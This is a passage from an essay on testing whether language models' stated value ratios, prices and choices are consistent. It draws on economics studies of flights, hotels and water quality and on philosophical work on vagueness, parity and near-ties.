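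The check against separately stated values assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which economists call quasi-linearity. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $300 for flight A and $420 for flight B, and the fares are $220 and $360. A leaves the user $80 better off and B $60, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A. If the model instead says that B could cost $30 more and still match A, its answers are $50 apart and favor different flights.

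The path check uses only questions about pairs of offers. The researcher adds a third offer, M, and asks about A against M and M against B. The two price changes should add up to the price change for A against B.

Each model answered 300 questions, 240 about pairs of offers and 60 about single items. It answered each question 15 times, in separate conversations. The questions covered three descriptions of a user for each of the three kinds of product, which made nine groups. In each group, Ford and colleagues found the item values that best fitted all the average answers, then tested whether the remaining misfit was larger than random variation would produce. Five models failed this test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four.

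| | Path checks failed | Separate-value checks failed | Best-fit error, flights | Best-fit error, apartments | Best-fit error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
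| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The errors are percentages of the average listed price. A perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of the checks by chance, and Qwen failed its path checks about that often.

Qwen's best-fit error for the first group of apartments was $67 and Claude's was $28, but only Claude's was statistically significant. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more from call to call, which makes a discrepancy of a given size harder to detect. Counting failed tests therefore favors noisy models, so it doesn't show that Qwen is the most consistent. The size of the error is a better measure, although with only 15 calls per question, some of Qwen's error is also noise.

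The hotel errors are much larger than the others, partly because the hotel set had only three rooms. The fit therefore had just three adjustable values to match 23 average answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers in the flight set. Dividing the squared errors by the number of checks, instead of the number of questions, puts the worst flight or apartment error at about 9% and the best hotel error at about 20%, so the number of adjustable values explains only part of the gap. The hotel set also combined each room with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, and the quasi-linear assumption requires a room's value to stay the same at all three. A model might take a price of $1,000 as a sign of a better room or a richer user. Ford and colleagues did not identify the cause.

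Many of the failures would not change a decision. Claude clearly favored different offers under the two formats in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen did so in 2.1%. Someone choosing the better of two flights would rarely notice the inconsistency, but would often notice it when estimating how much better that flight was.

### From sums of dollars to products of ratios

The path check on dollars has the same form as the consistency condition for a matrix. Let $d_{AB}$ be the price change that makes A and B equally good. The check requires

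$$d_{AB} = d_{AM} + d_{MB}.$$

In a consistent matrix, the logged ratios add up in the same way:

$$l_{AB} = l_{AM} + l_{MB}.$$

The gap between the two sides is the triangle discrepancy. Ford and colleagues also show that average answers about pairs fit a single set of values if and only if they add up to zero around every closed loop. The same condition determines whether logged ratios fit a single set of weights.

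A ratio matrix therefore contains only path checks. In all six models, checks against separate values failed more often than path checks (83.3% versus 38.5% for GPT-5.5). Likewise, a model's ratios may agree with its answers in another format less well than a low CR suggests. A study of moral ratios can add the missing check by asking the model about each outcome alone and computing the errors $e_{ij}$ from the earlier equation.

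Ford and colleagues also tested longer paths by splitting four gradual changes, two in apartment size and two in flight time, into as many as 16 steps each. With two steps, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps was 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it was 10.5% to 36.2%. Four examples can't establish a general rule, but a small bias repeated at every step would produce this pattern. With ratios, overstating each of 16 steps by 5% would inflate the final ratio by a factor of 2.2. This is a reason to ask about distant outcomes directly, even when a chain of easier comparisons connects them.

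### Tests that need no correct answer

Economists who put a value on clean water or wild landscapes have no market price to check their surveys against, so they test whether people's answers respond to the things that should matter. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these tests to six language models, using a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a household with a stated income on whether to vote for a policy that would cost it a yearly tax for five years. They varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, along with the income, the improvement in water quality and the region, and collected 16,200 votes.

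Support should, at a minimum, fall as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. At that tax level, GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time, while the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, almost never did.

Scope tests check whether a model values a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. In one test, a policy delivered everything that another did and more, and the only violation was within the range of noise. Another test compared the household's own watershed with a region about 25 times larger that contained it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the larger region less in five of eight comparisons. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $1,620 a year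 for the local watershed and $919 for the whole region.

In 69 comparisons, the value of a policy never fell as income rose. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many values were above the $3,000 limit, and a model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income. The newest models' values were about four to six times the human averages, and rose faster with income than people's usually do. Alexander and Kling conclude that these tests can show that answers are coherent, but not that they are correct.

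Scope tests work well for moral ratios, and a consistent matrix of ratios can still fail them. Suppose a model's weights are 5 for preventing one death, 4 for preventing ten deaths and 1 for preventing a broken leg. All the ratios could fit these weights perfectly, even though preventing ten deaths has a lower weight than preventing one. A researcher can include nested outcomes among the items and check that the larger one never has the lower weight, without requiring ten deaths to count exactly ten times as much as one. The income test has no obvious equivalent for a model's own values.

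### When formats change the price but not the ratio

Alexander and Kling also asked four of the older models for the highest tax a household should accept. For a household earning $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, yet it had endorsed a $3,000 tax in every vote for a household earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini's median answers ranged from $400 to $1,200, which also conflicts with most of its votes on the $3,000 tax. Even within the open-ended format, letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

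If reasoning multiplies every price a model gives by 2.8, the ratio between any two prices stays the same, so the change could leave a ratio matrix unchanged. The weights would change only if reasoning multiplied some outcomes' prices by more than others. A researcher should therefore divide each price by the price of a common reference item in the same format before comparing formats.

Hotel choices show both kinds of change. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose one room from each of 240 pairs on a user's behalf. They fitted a choice model to the answers and divided each feature's effect by the effect of price to estimate what the language model would in effect pay for that feature. When the prompt said that an employer was paying and wanted the guest to be comfortable, every price implied by Gemini 3.1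 Pro's choices rose at least 26-fold. The implied price of access to the hotel's club went from HK$849 to HK$92,562. These increases were so large because room price had nearly stopped affecting the choices, which made the divisor close to zero. But the ratio between the implied prices of any two features changed by no more than a factor of about five.

In another test, deleting breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club lowered Llama 3.3 70B's value for club access from HK$1,874 to HK$864. That would more than halve the ratio of club access to any feature whose value stayed the same. Some of the drop may be reasonable, since the shorter text leaves the benefits unclear, but Reusens and colleagues warn that sellers could exploit models by describing a feature at greater length. For moral comparisons, the descriptions of the outcomes should be similar in length and detail.

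### Gaps that noise can explain

In 1971, psychologists reported that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers took such reversals as evidence that people lack stable preferences and form them to fit the question. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce a gap between choices and valuations if one format is noisier than the other.

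Suppose a model values preventing one case of blindness as much as preventing four broken legs. A researcher asks it to choose between preventing one case of blindness and preventing six broken legs, and separately asks how many broken legs would equal one case of blindness. If choices vary by a typical factor of 1.8 and stated numbers by a factor of 1.35, the model will choose the six legs 75% of the time but state a number below six 91% of the time. These percentages differ even though the underlying value is the same, so testing whether they are equal is valid only if both formats have the same noise.

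A weaker comparison is still possible if the noise is symmetric. Both percentages must then be on the same side of 50%, because a respondent who prefers the six legs will favor them more than half the time in either format. Researchers can rarely apply this test to one person because they don't have enough repeated answers, so they apply it to groups and need extra assumptions about how people differ. A language model can answer each question hundreds of times, so a researcher can apply the test to a single model, one wording at a time.

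O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed 747 experiments on human choices between bets, 323 from earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies. The usual test for equal percentages rejected stable preferences in 67% of the first set and 55% of the second, while the test based on 50% rejected them in only 20% and 12%. The recent studies also recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more sensitive analysis. It rejected equal average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, though the differences had no overall direction. Noise therefore explains many of the gaps between percentages but probably not all. However, the analysis assumes that preferences and noise follow normal curves, and some of its rejections could come from that assumption.

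Much of the evidence on language models withstands this objection. Ford and colleagues compared average amounts and allowed for sampling error, so noise that averages to zero can't account for most of the gaps they found. Haiku's answers about water quality fail even the test based on 50%, because it endorsed a $3,000 tax every time although its typical maximum was far lower. Symmetric noise can't explain that, but a habit of answering yes could. Alexander and Kling didn't reverse the order of the yes and no options, so they couldn't rule out such a habit. Noise may also be asymmetric. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite theories in which imprecise perception of value pushes answers in different directions in different tasks.

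A researcher can test whether a model's choices match its stated ratios by offering it a trade set at the average of many stated ratios and checking whether it chooses each side half the time. A single stated ratio is too noisy for this test. An unusually high one is partly the result of chance, so the model's true point of indifference is probably lower, and it will tend to choose the larger quantity. Averaging largely avoids this problem.

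Agreement between formats also depends on whether the model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with the choices they made in concrete scenarios. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removed weak preferences and substantially raised the correlation with forced choices in the scenarios. When the scenarios allowed neutral answers, many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A low correlation may mean that few choices were left to rank, so a study should report neutral answers separately.

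A model's choices in a survey may not predict its decisions when other agents are involved. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict models' choices in games about sharing resources, even after allowing for decision errors.

### Predicting a user or reporting a value

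In the studies of flights, hotels and water quality, the models answered on behalf of someone else, so the inconsistencies may not reflect the models' own values. A user who says only that price matters most could have many different valuations, and a model may imagine a different user in each conversation.

Even with that vagueness, the average answers will fit one set of dollar values if each imagined user is consistent and the mix of users is the same for every question, as with a mixture of consistent scales. The failures that Ford and colleagues found require something more, such as a question that changes which user the model imagines, as a hotel offer at $1,000 a night could.

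A similar shift could occur when a model reports its own moral values. Asking what a health service should pay to prevent a broken leg may lead the model to draw on hospital budgets, while asking how many broken legs are as bad as one death may lead it to draw on philosophical examples. The ratings of monetary gains and losses are the closest evidence, because the models gave them in the first person and the results still changed with the format. But those questions were about feelings and small sums of money. A direct test would ask a model to value the same moral outcomes using ratios, prices and choices between quantities, once by its own judgment and once on behalf of a described user. If its answers were inconsistent across formats only when it answered for the user, the problem would probably be its picture of the user.

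## Reasonable vagueness: ranges, ties and incomparable outcomes

A model may have settled views about injuries but no exact answer to how many broken legs are as bad as one case of blindness. Most people don't have one either. If the model must pick a single number, its picks in separate conversations can conflict. Counting every such conflict as a fault would hold models to a standard that careful people don't meet.

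### Why there may be no exact ratio

Sometimes a respondent's answer is vague only because the question leaves out facts. "Preventing a case of blindness" could refer to someone aged eight or eighty, and how it compares with preventing a broken leg could reasonably differ between the two. A researcher can add the missing details to the prompt. If the answers then settle on one number, the respondent's values were already exact.

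A respondent who is exactly indifferent between preventing one case of blindness and preventing five broken legs has an exact ratio of 5. Even a slight improvement to either option should make the respondent prefer it. If the ratio is vague, two broken legs are clearly too few to equal one case of blindness and fifty are clearly too many, but the respondent's values give no reason to choose 5 over 4 or 6.

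Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Some philosophers also believe in parity, a relation between two outcomes that can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

If someone gives preventing a death absolute priority over preventing weeks of flu, the comparison is clear but has no finite ratio. They would prevent the death even if the alternative were preventing a billion weeks of flu. A matrix of positive numbers can't represent this. A model might write 1,000,000 because the prompt asked for a number, and the fit would then treat that as an exact ratio. To check, a researcher can ask the model to choose between preventing the death and preventing a thousand times as many weeks of flu as its number. If the model still chooses to prevent the death, it gave the number only as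 a substitute for saying that no amount of flu would be enough.

Absolute priority must also be consistent with the other ratios in the matrix. If value grows in proportion to number, a respondent who accepts finite ratios for death over blindness, blindness over a broken leg, and a broken leg over flu must also accept a finite ratio for death over flu. Chang (2002) suspects in *The Possibility of Parity* that unbridgeable gaps between kinds of value are rare, because a very poor example of one kind can usually be compared with a superb example of the other. For instance, extending a dying person's life by a minute might not outweigh sparing a million people the flu.

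### The small-improvement test

A short test can rule out exact indifference. It needs three judgments:

1. Preventing one case of blindness is neither better nor worse than preventing five broken legs.
2. Preventing five broken legs and a sprained wrist is better than preventing five broken legs.
3. Preventing five broken legs and a sprained wrist is still not better than preventing the blindness.

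If the blindness and the five legs were equally good, anything better than the five legs would also be better than the blindness. That contradicts the third judgment, so the two can't be equal. Chang's example is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. Neither seems better, and adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't change that.

One objection is that the respondent may just not know which is better. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems impossible, because people have special authority about how things taste to them. A person who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. This reply is weaker for a language model, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own behavior were barely related to what they actually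 did.

Chang also has a version that doesn't depend on any particular judgment. It starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than the philosophical one, and raises the salary a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. If a one-dollar raise can never change the legal career from worse to better, then at some salary in between it must be neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar difference would change it from worse to better after all.

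Noise makes the test hard to run on a model that must choose one of the two options. Suppose a model has an exact scale on which one case of blindness equals five broken legs, its choices vary by a typical factor of 1.35, and the sprained wrist adds 1% to the value of the five legs. The wrist should then raise the share of choices for the legs from 50% to about 51.3%. Detecting a change this small would take nearly 6,000 answers, and with fewer, the test can't distinguish a noisy exact scale from a vague one.

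Larger improvements are more informative. If a model has an exact but noisy scale, it starts choosing the legs more often as soon as the researcher adds anything. If it picks arbitrarily whenever neither side is clearly better, its share of choices for the legs should stay near 50% for a while and then rise quickly. But a model could also use a mixture of scales, settling on a different acceptable ratio in each conversation. Its choices would then change gradually, as they do with noise, so a gradual change doesn't rule out vagueness.

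### Parity or vagueness

Chang's case for parity combines the small-improvement test with an argument that the two items can still be compared. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that the test shows they weren't equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

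The argument doesn't cover every case. Chang allows for rules that don't balance one consideration against another, such as a rule that one state of affairs is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. If two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another, this rule makes the states incomparable. Raising the first person from 9 to 10 in the second state is enough to make that state better. Moral outcomes that affect different people could be incomparable in this way.

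The main objection to Chang's argument is that it resembles a sorites, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that if "comparable" is vague, the argument is most plausibly a sorites, and if the word is precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against opponents. Chang had anticipated part of this objection and replied that comparability doesn't seem to come in degrees, but admitted that this reply may not be decisive.

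The philosopher John Broome argues that hard comparisons are hard because "better than" is vague, much as "red" is. Preventing one case of blindness is clearly better than preventing a few broken legs and clearly worse than preventing a very large number of them. If parity existed, then for some numbers in between, preventing the broken legs would definitely be neither better nor worse than preventing the blindness, nor equally good. Since "better" is vague, there would also be borderline numbers between these and the clearly better ones. Preventing a borderline number of broken legs would definitely not be worse than preventing the blindness, but it would be unsettled whether it was better. Broome's "collapsing principle" states that any such option is definitely better, which means it isn't borderline. Broome concludes that parity can't exist and that the cases in the middle are only vague.

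In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson objects that the principle is either false or empty. His counterexample is a traveller who wants only to visit a large country. France is borderline large and Ireland is definitely not. Ireland therefore can't be a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle makes France definitely better. That is possible only if France is definitely large. But China is definitely large, so the same reasoning makes China definitely better than France, which is possible only if France is definitely not large. The principle produces a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case of this kind, and if there are no borderline cases, it has nothing to apply to.

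This refutes one argument for the vagueness view but not the view itself. Broome has accepted the counterexample and now relies mainly on other considerations. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the view without the principle.

A model's answers to the small-improvement test can't settle this dispute, because both sides predict the same answers. But the vagueness view suggests a further test. On a standard account, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings. For value ratios, each acceptable way of making every comparison precise is an exact scale. Vague but coherent values should therefore fit at least one exact scale. Someone who believes in parity could require the same by treating a range as the set of ratios that a reasonable person may adopt.

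### Ties that don't carry over

Near-equal outcomes create another kind of reasonable conflict. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, described preferences that depend on differences large enough to notice. He imagined a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups that run from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person is indifferent between neighboring cups because they can't tell them apart, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

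In the simplest version, the respondent prefers *x* to *y* only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold:

$$u(x) - u(y) > \delta.$$

Differences in utility of $\delta$ or less count as ties. Indifference can then fail to be transitive, but strict preferences can't form a cycle. Each strict preference goes from a higher utility to one more than $\delta$ lower, so a chain of them can't return to its starting point.

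By the same reasoning, a loop that mixes preferences with ties must contain more ties than preferences, because a tie can raise utility by at most $\delta$. Kułakowski counts a triple as inconsistent if A ties with B and B with C but the respondent prefers A to C. That triple satisfies the rule, since it has two ties and one preference. His four-item example breaks the rule, because the loop from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1 has two preferences (1 over 2 and 3 over 4) and two ties.

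For ratios, the threshold for a tie could be a constant factor, which is a constant distance on a logarithmic scale. This would match Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to the size of the stimulus, as *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* explains. If a respondent treats ratios below 1.3 as ties, an outcome worth 1.2 would tie with outcomes worth 1 and 1.44, but the respondent would prefer the outcome worth 1.44 to the one worth 1. We don't know whether judgments of moral value follow Weber's law.

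But thresholds don't explain the small-improvement cases well. Suppose a respondent finds preventing anywhere from four to eight broken legs neither better nor worse than preventing one case of blindness. The respondent clearly prefers preventing eight broken legs to six, and six to four, yet ties both eight and four with the blindness. That loop has two preferences and two ties, so it breaks the rule. Luce also let the threshold vary along the scale, but that doesn't allow this pattern either. Numbers of broken legs are easy to compare with each other and hard to compare with blindness, so the amount of vagueness has to depend on which outcomes are being compared.

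### How forced answers create cycles

Now suppose the prompt allows only two answers. The model chooses to prevent one case of blindness rather than six broken legs. In another conversation, it chooses to prevent five broken legs rather than one case of blindness. It also chooses to prevent six broken legs rather than five. Each choice is defensible on its own, but together they form a cycle. If the model picks at random whenever neither side is clearly better, it will produce this cycle a quarter of the time.

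Repeating the questions removes the cycle if the picks are random, but not if they come from a fixed habit, such as favoring whichever outcome has the more vivid description. So even a cycle that recurs across many conversations may come from arbitrary tie-breaking between outcomes the model can't rank.

An option such as "neither is clearly better" helps to test this, but only if the model uses it selectively. A model that also declines to choose between preventing blindness and preventing one broken leg is avoiding the question. If the model chooses firmly in easy cases, and the cycle disappears once it can decline the hard ones, vagueness is a good explanation for the cycle.

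Demanding exact numbers has a similar effect. Suppose a model regards any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable for each pair among three outcomes. It could then give a ratio of 1.2 for the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. These answers form a cycle, even though each is within the acceptable range and a ratio of 1 for all three pairs would also have been acceptable.

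### The range test

A researcher can avoid forcing an exact answer by asking for the lowest and highest ratios that the model would accept as reasonable. The prompt should state the relevant facts, so that the range reflects vagueness in the values and not uncertainty about the outcomes. The researcher should ask for the two ends in separate conversations and average the logarithms of the answers.

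Let $L_{ij}$ and $U_{ij}$ be the lowest and highest acceptable ratios of *i* to *j*. The ranges fit a single scale if there are positive weights with

$$L_{ij} \le \frac{w_i}{w_j} \le U_{ij} \quad \text{for all pairs.}$$

In terms of the logged weights $b_i$, this becomes

$$b_i - b_j \le \log U_{ij}, \qquad b_j - b_i \le -\log L_{ij}.$$

Each condition limits the difference between two unknowns, so computer scientists call the set a system of difference constraints. If we add up the conditions around a closed loop of outcomes, the unknowns cancel, and the limits must add up to zero or more. A loop that fails this test is called a negative cycle, and a single one rules out every scale, though it need not involve a cycle of preferences. If there are no negative cycles, at least one scale fits, and a standard shortest-path program will find one.

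Suppose the ranges for A/B and B/C are both 3 to 5. Then A/C must lie between 9 (3 × 3) and 25 (5 × 5). If the stated range for A/C is 2 to 4, no scale can fit all three ranges. In base-2 logarithms, the upper limit of 4 for A/C contributes 2 and the two lower limits of 3 together contribute −3.17, which gives a negative cycle of −1.17. If the stated range for A/C is instead 8 to 20, it overlaps with 9 to 25, and weights of 16, 4 and 1 for A, B and C satisfy all three ranges.

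The consistency ratio can get these two cases the wrong way round, because it depends on which exact numbers the respondent happens to pick:

| Range for A/B | Range for B/C | Range for A/C | Does a scale fit? | Possible exact answers | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 | no | 3, 3 and 4 | 0.07 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 8 to 20 | yes | 5, 5 and 8 | 0.14 |

The first set of answers passes the usual cutoff of 0.1 even though the ranges behind it are incompatible, and the second fails even though its ranges are compatible.

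We can also measure how badly a range test fails by how far the ranges must be stretched before a scale fits. In the first case, both ends of every range must be stretched by a factor of 1.31, the cube root of 9/4. A researcher can compare that factor with how much the stated ends vary between conversations. Some variation is expected because a vague value has no exact boundaries, so a small failure may be only noise.

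A model can pass the test just by giving very wide ranges. If every range includes 1, equal weights satisfy all of them, so a model that answered "between a thousandth and a thousand times" to every question would pass without expressing any view. A model that answered "between 1 and a million times" whenever it ranked one outcome higher would also pass, but its answers would reveal only its ranking.

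One way to check whether the ranges are informative is to shuffle them among the pairs and run the test again. If the shuffled ranges usually also fit a scale, passing is only weak evidence that the model's values are coherent. With ranges of 3 to 5, 3 to 5 and 8 to 20, there are three possible arrangements, and only the one that gives the widest range to A/C passes. Three outcomes are too few for a convincing result, but ten outcomes give 45 ranges to shuffle.

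The ends of the ranges should also stay roughly the same when the wording or presentation order changes, and exact answers from other conversations should mostly fall inside the ranges. The ranges should predict choices as well. A model that considers one case of blindness as bad as four to eight broken legs should reliably choose to prevent the blindness rather than two broken legs, and twenty broken legs rather than the blindness. If its choices vary even in these cases, its stated range is too narrow. Difference constraints are standard mathematics, but no study seems to have applied this test to a language model's moral values.

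### When the question changes the context

Reasonable values can even fail the range test if the comparison itself affects how the respondent thinks about the outcomes. Comparing blindness with deafness may bring communication to mind, while comparing it with the loss of a hand may bring manual work to mind. A respondent could therefore value preventing blindness at 2 times preventing deafness, and preventing deafness the same as preventing the loss of a hand, but preventing blindness at only 1.2 times preventing the loss of a hand. The ratio between blindness and the loss of a hand is then 2 when calculated through deafness, but 1.2 when the respondent compares the two directly.

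Reciprocity would still hold in that example. Swapping the two outcomes keeps the same pair in the question, so the answer of 2 would become 1/2. Reciprocity fails only if the relative value the model assigns to the two outcomes depends on which one the question uses as the unit of measurement.

Answers that violate reciprocity can be reasonable when the question leaves the situation open. Asked how many times as valuable a meal is as a night's shelter, a respondent might picture a hungry person who already has somewhere to sleep, and answer 2. Asked the reverse, they might picture someone who has eaten but has nowhere to sleep, and again answer 2. An order bias that doubled the value of whichever item came first would produce the same numbers.

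To separate the two explanations, a researcher can describe the situation in full and ask again in both directions. If the prompt says that the person has neither food nor shelter, the situation is the same in either order, and the two answers should be reciprocals. If both answers are still 2, context is unlikely to explain the inconsistency. The same check works for a conflict among three outcomes if every prompt lists the effects of each injury. Without this check, any inconsistency could be attributed to context.

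### How consistent six researchers were

A ratio study that Nuño Sempere ran with people gives some idea of what to expect. He asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to compare 15 research documents using the web tool described earlier. The documents ranged from a short wiki entry to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours making the comparisons.

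The researchers' rankings were fairly similar, but their ratios differed widely. The most valuable document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the least valuable for one researcher, and about 4 trillion times as much for another. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One gave ratios of 2, 100 and 2 along a chain of documents, which implies that the first was worth 400 times as much as the last, but put the figure at only 33 when comparing the two directly.

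In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) reanalyzed the data by fitting each researcher's logged ratios with least squares. The typical error was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 for five of the six researchers and about 9 for the sixth, Gavin Leech. Removing four unusual answers reduced Leech's error to 2.4. Sempere had considered Leech generally consistent, partly because Leech had made a special effort to be. A few extreme answers can therefore dominate a least-squares measure, and Moss recommends methods that are less sensitive to them.

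The derived values were very imprecise. Leech's answers put Shannon's work at between 135 and 150,000 times the value of a reference document, with 95% confidence. When all six researchers' answers were combined, the interval still ran from 44 to 10,740. Agreement between the researchers, which Moss found impressive, was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because this was measured on logged values spread over many powers of ten, the researchers could still disagree widely about any one document.

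By this standard, a factor-of-two conflict between death and a broken leg would be unremarkable. But the comparison is generous to models, because the researchers faced much factual uncertainty. Moss points out that it is hard to say how soon someone else would have invented information theory without Shannon. Inconsistencies also aren't reasonable just because experts have them. Sempere thought that the researchers' assessments might be undeveloped, and that more time would have improved them.

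Moss advises people not to aim for consistency and to "follow the priming of the shown items" instead. This advice comes closer than anything else in this literature to supporting ratios that depend on the pair, but Moss justifies it statistically and doesn't argue that each pair's ratio is correct in its own context. If people adjust each answer to match earlier ones, the results depend on the order of the questions, whereas independent errors partly cancel out.

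Moss also doubts that asking people for distributions instead of single numbers is worthwhile, since the conflicts among their answers already show their uncertainty. For a language model, those conflicts may also come from rounding or position bias, so separately stated ranges are more useful. A range of 3 to 5 allows a factor of only 1.3 on either side of its midpoint. If the model's exact answers typically differ from the fitted scale by a factor of 2.4, ranges this narrow don't account for most of the conflict.

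### Does a model vary where experts disagree?

If a model's answers vary because a question has several reasonable answers, they might vary most where experts disagree most. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea. Six experts read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China and identified the values, such as security, that mattered most to each person. Four open models did the same, using four prompts and two ways of dividing up the transcripts. For each value, the researchers compared how much a model's answers varied across prompts with how much the experts disagreed.

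The two patterns were only loosely related, with rank correlations of 0.46 for Qwen3, 0.38 for Mistral, 0.33 for Llama and 0.31 for DeepSeek. Llama and Qwen3 also varied less than the experts did, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence, though with only 12 interviews the confidence intervals overlap. A model can match the experts' overall amount of variation without varying in the same places. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts, but it had the lowest correlation and was by far the worst at matching their average answers.

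These models were identifying other people's values and gave no ratios, so the result is only indirect evidence about moral comparisons. Disagreement between experts is also an imperfect measure of vagueness, because each expert could have an exact ratio and still disagree with the others. A more direct test would be to ask both people and models for ranges. If a model gave its widest ranges for the same pairs as people did, that would be some evidence that its vagueness comes from the outcomes and not from its sensitivity to prompts.

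## Shallow values: which inconsistencies reveal them

A model with vague values should give roughly the same range of ratios however the researcher asks. A stated value is shallow if it shifts with details irrelevant to worth, such as which outcome the question names first, or if it does not carry over to other questions and to behavior. Both vague and shallow values can produce conflicting ratios, but shallow values can also produce ratios that fit a scale perfectly.

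Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, use "shallow" to describe what a preference is about. They showed nine models a series of choices in which a user always preferred, for example, options that avoided harm and used formal language. They then offered options that separated the two features and asked which the user would pick. The models followed the moral principle only 30% of the time. Here, "shallow" concerns stability, so a stated concern about harm may be shallow even when a stable preference for formal language is not. The same method could still help with ratios. If a study describes worse injuries more vividly, a researcher can swap the styles and see whether the ratios depend on the injury or the style.

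### Three hard cases

Suppose a model picks weights of 10, 5 and 1 for three injuries at the start of a conversation, then answers every ratio question by dividing one weight by another. The ratios are shallow if the model picks different weights in a new conversation, or if its choices don't match the weights. If it picks the same weights in every conversation and chooses accordingly, it is hard to say what is shallow about the ratios, even though the model made up the weights on the spot. People also work out some of their values only when asked.

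A firm conviction can look shallow when a model has to express it as a number. A model that gives preventing a death absolute priority over preventing flu might put the ratio at 1,000 in one conversation and a million in the next. Its priority stays the same even though the numbers are arbitrary. "Shallow" therefore has to describe a particular claim, not a whole topic or model.

The last case is a value that rightly changes with context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how often models choose a premium product over a cheaper one. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. A treat is a reason to buy something nicer. Whether a gift card is also a reason is less clear, although people respond to similar cues. A model's answers alone can't show which features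 of the context should affect worth, so a researcher has to justify that choice separately, preferably before seeing the results.

### Orderly values with an arbitrary starting point

People are also known to make up scales on the spot. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

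In another experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise and considered a hypothetical payment for hearing it again. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of it. They asked for 40 cents on average if the hypothetical payment had been 10 cents, and 60 cents if it had been 50. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the ratios between their prices for different durations did not differ significantly. A matrix of these ratios would therefore not reveal the effect of the anchor (the arbitrary starting number), because multiplying every price by 1.5 leaves every ratio unchanged.

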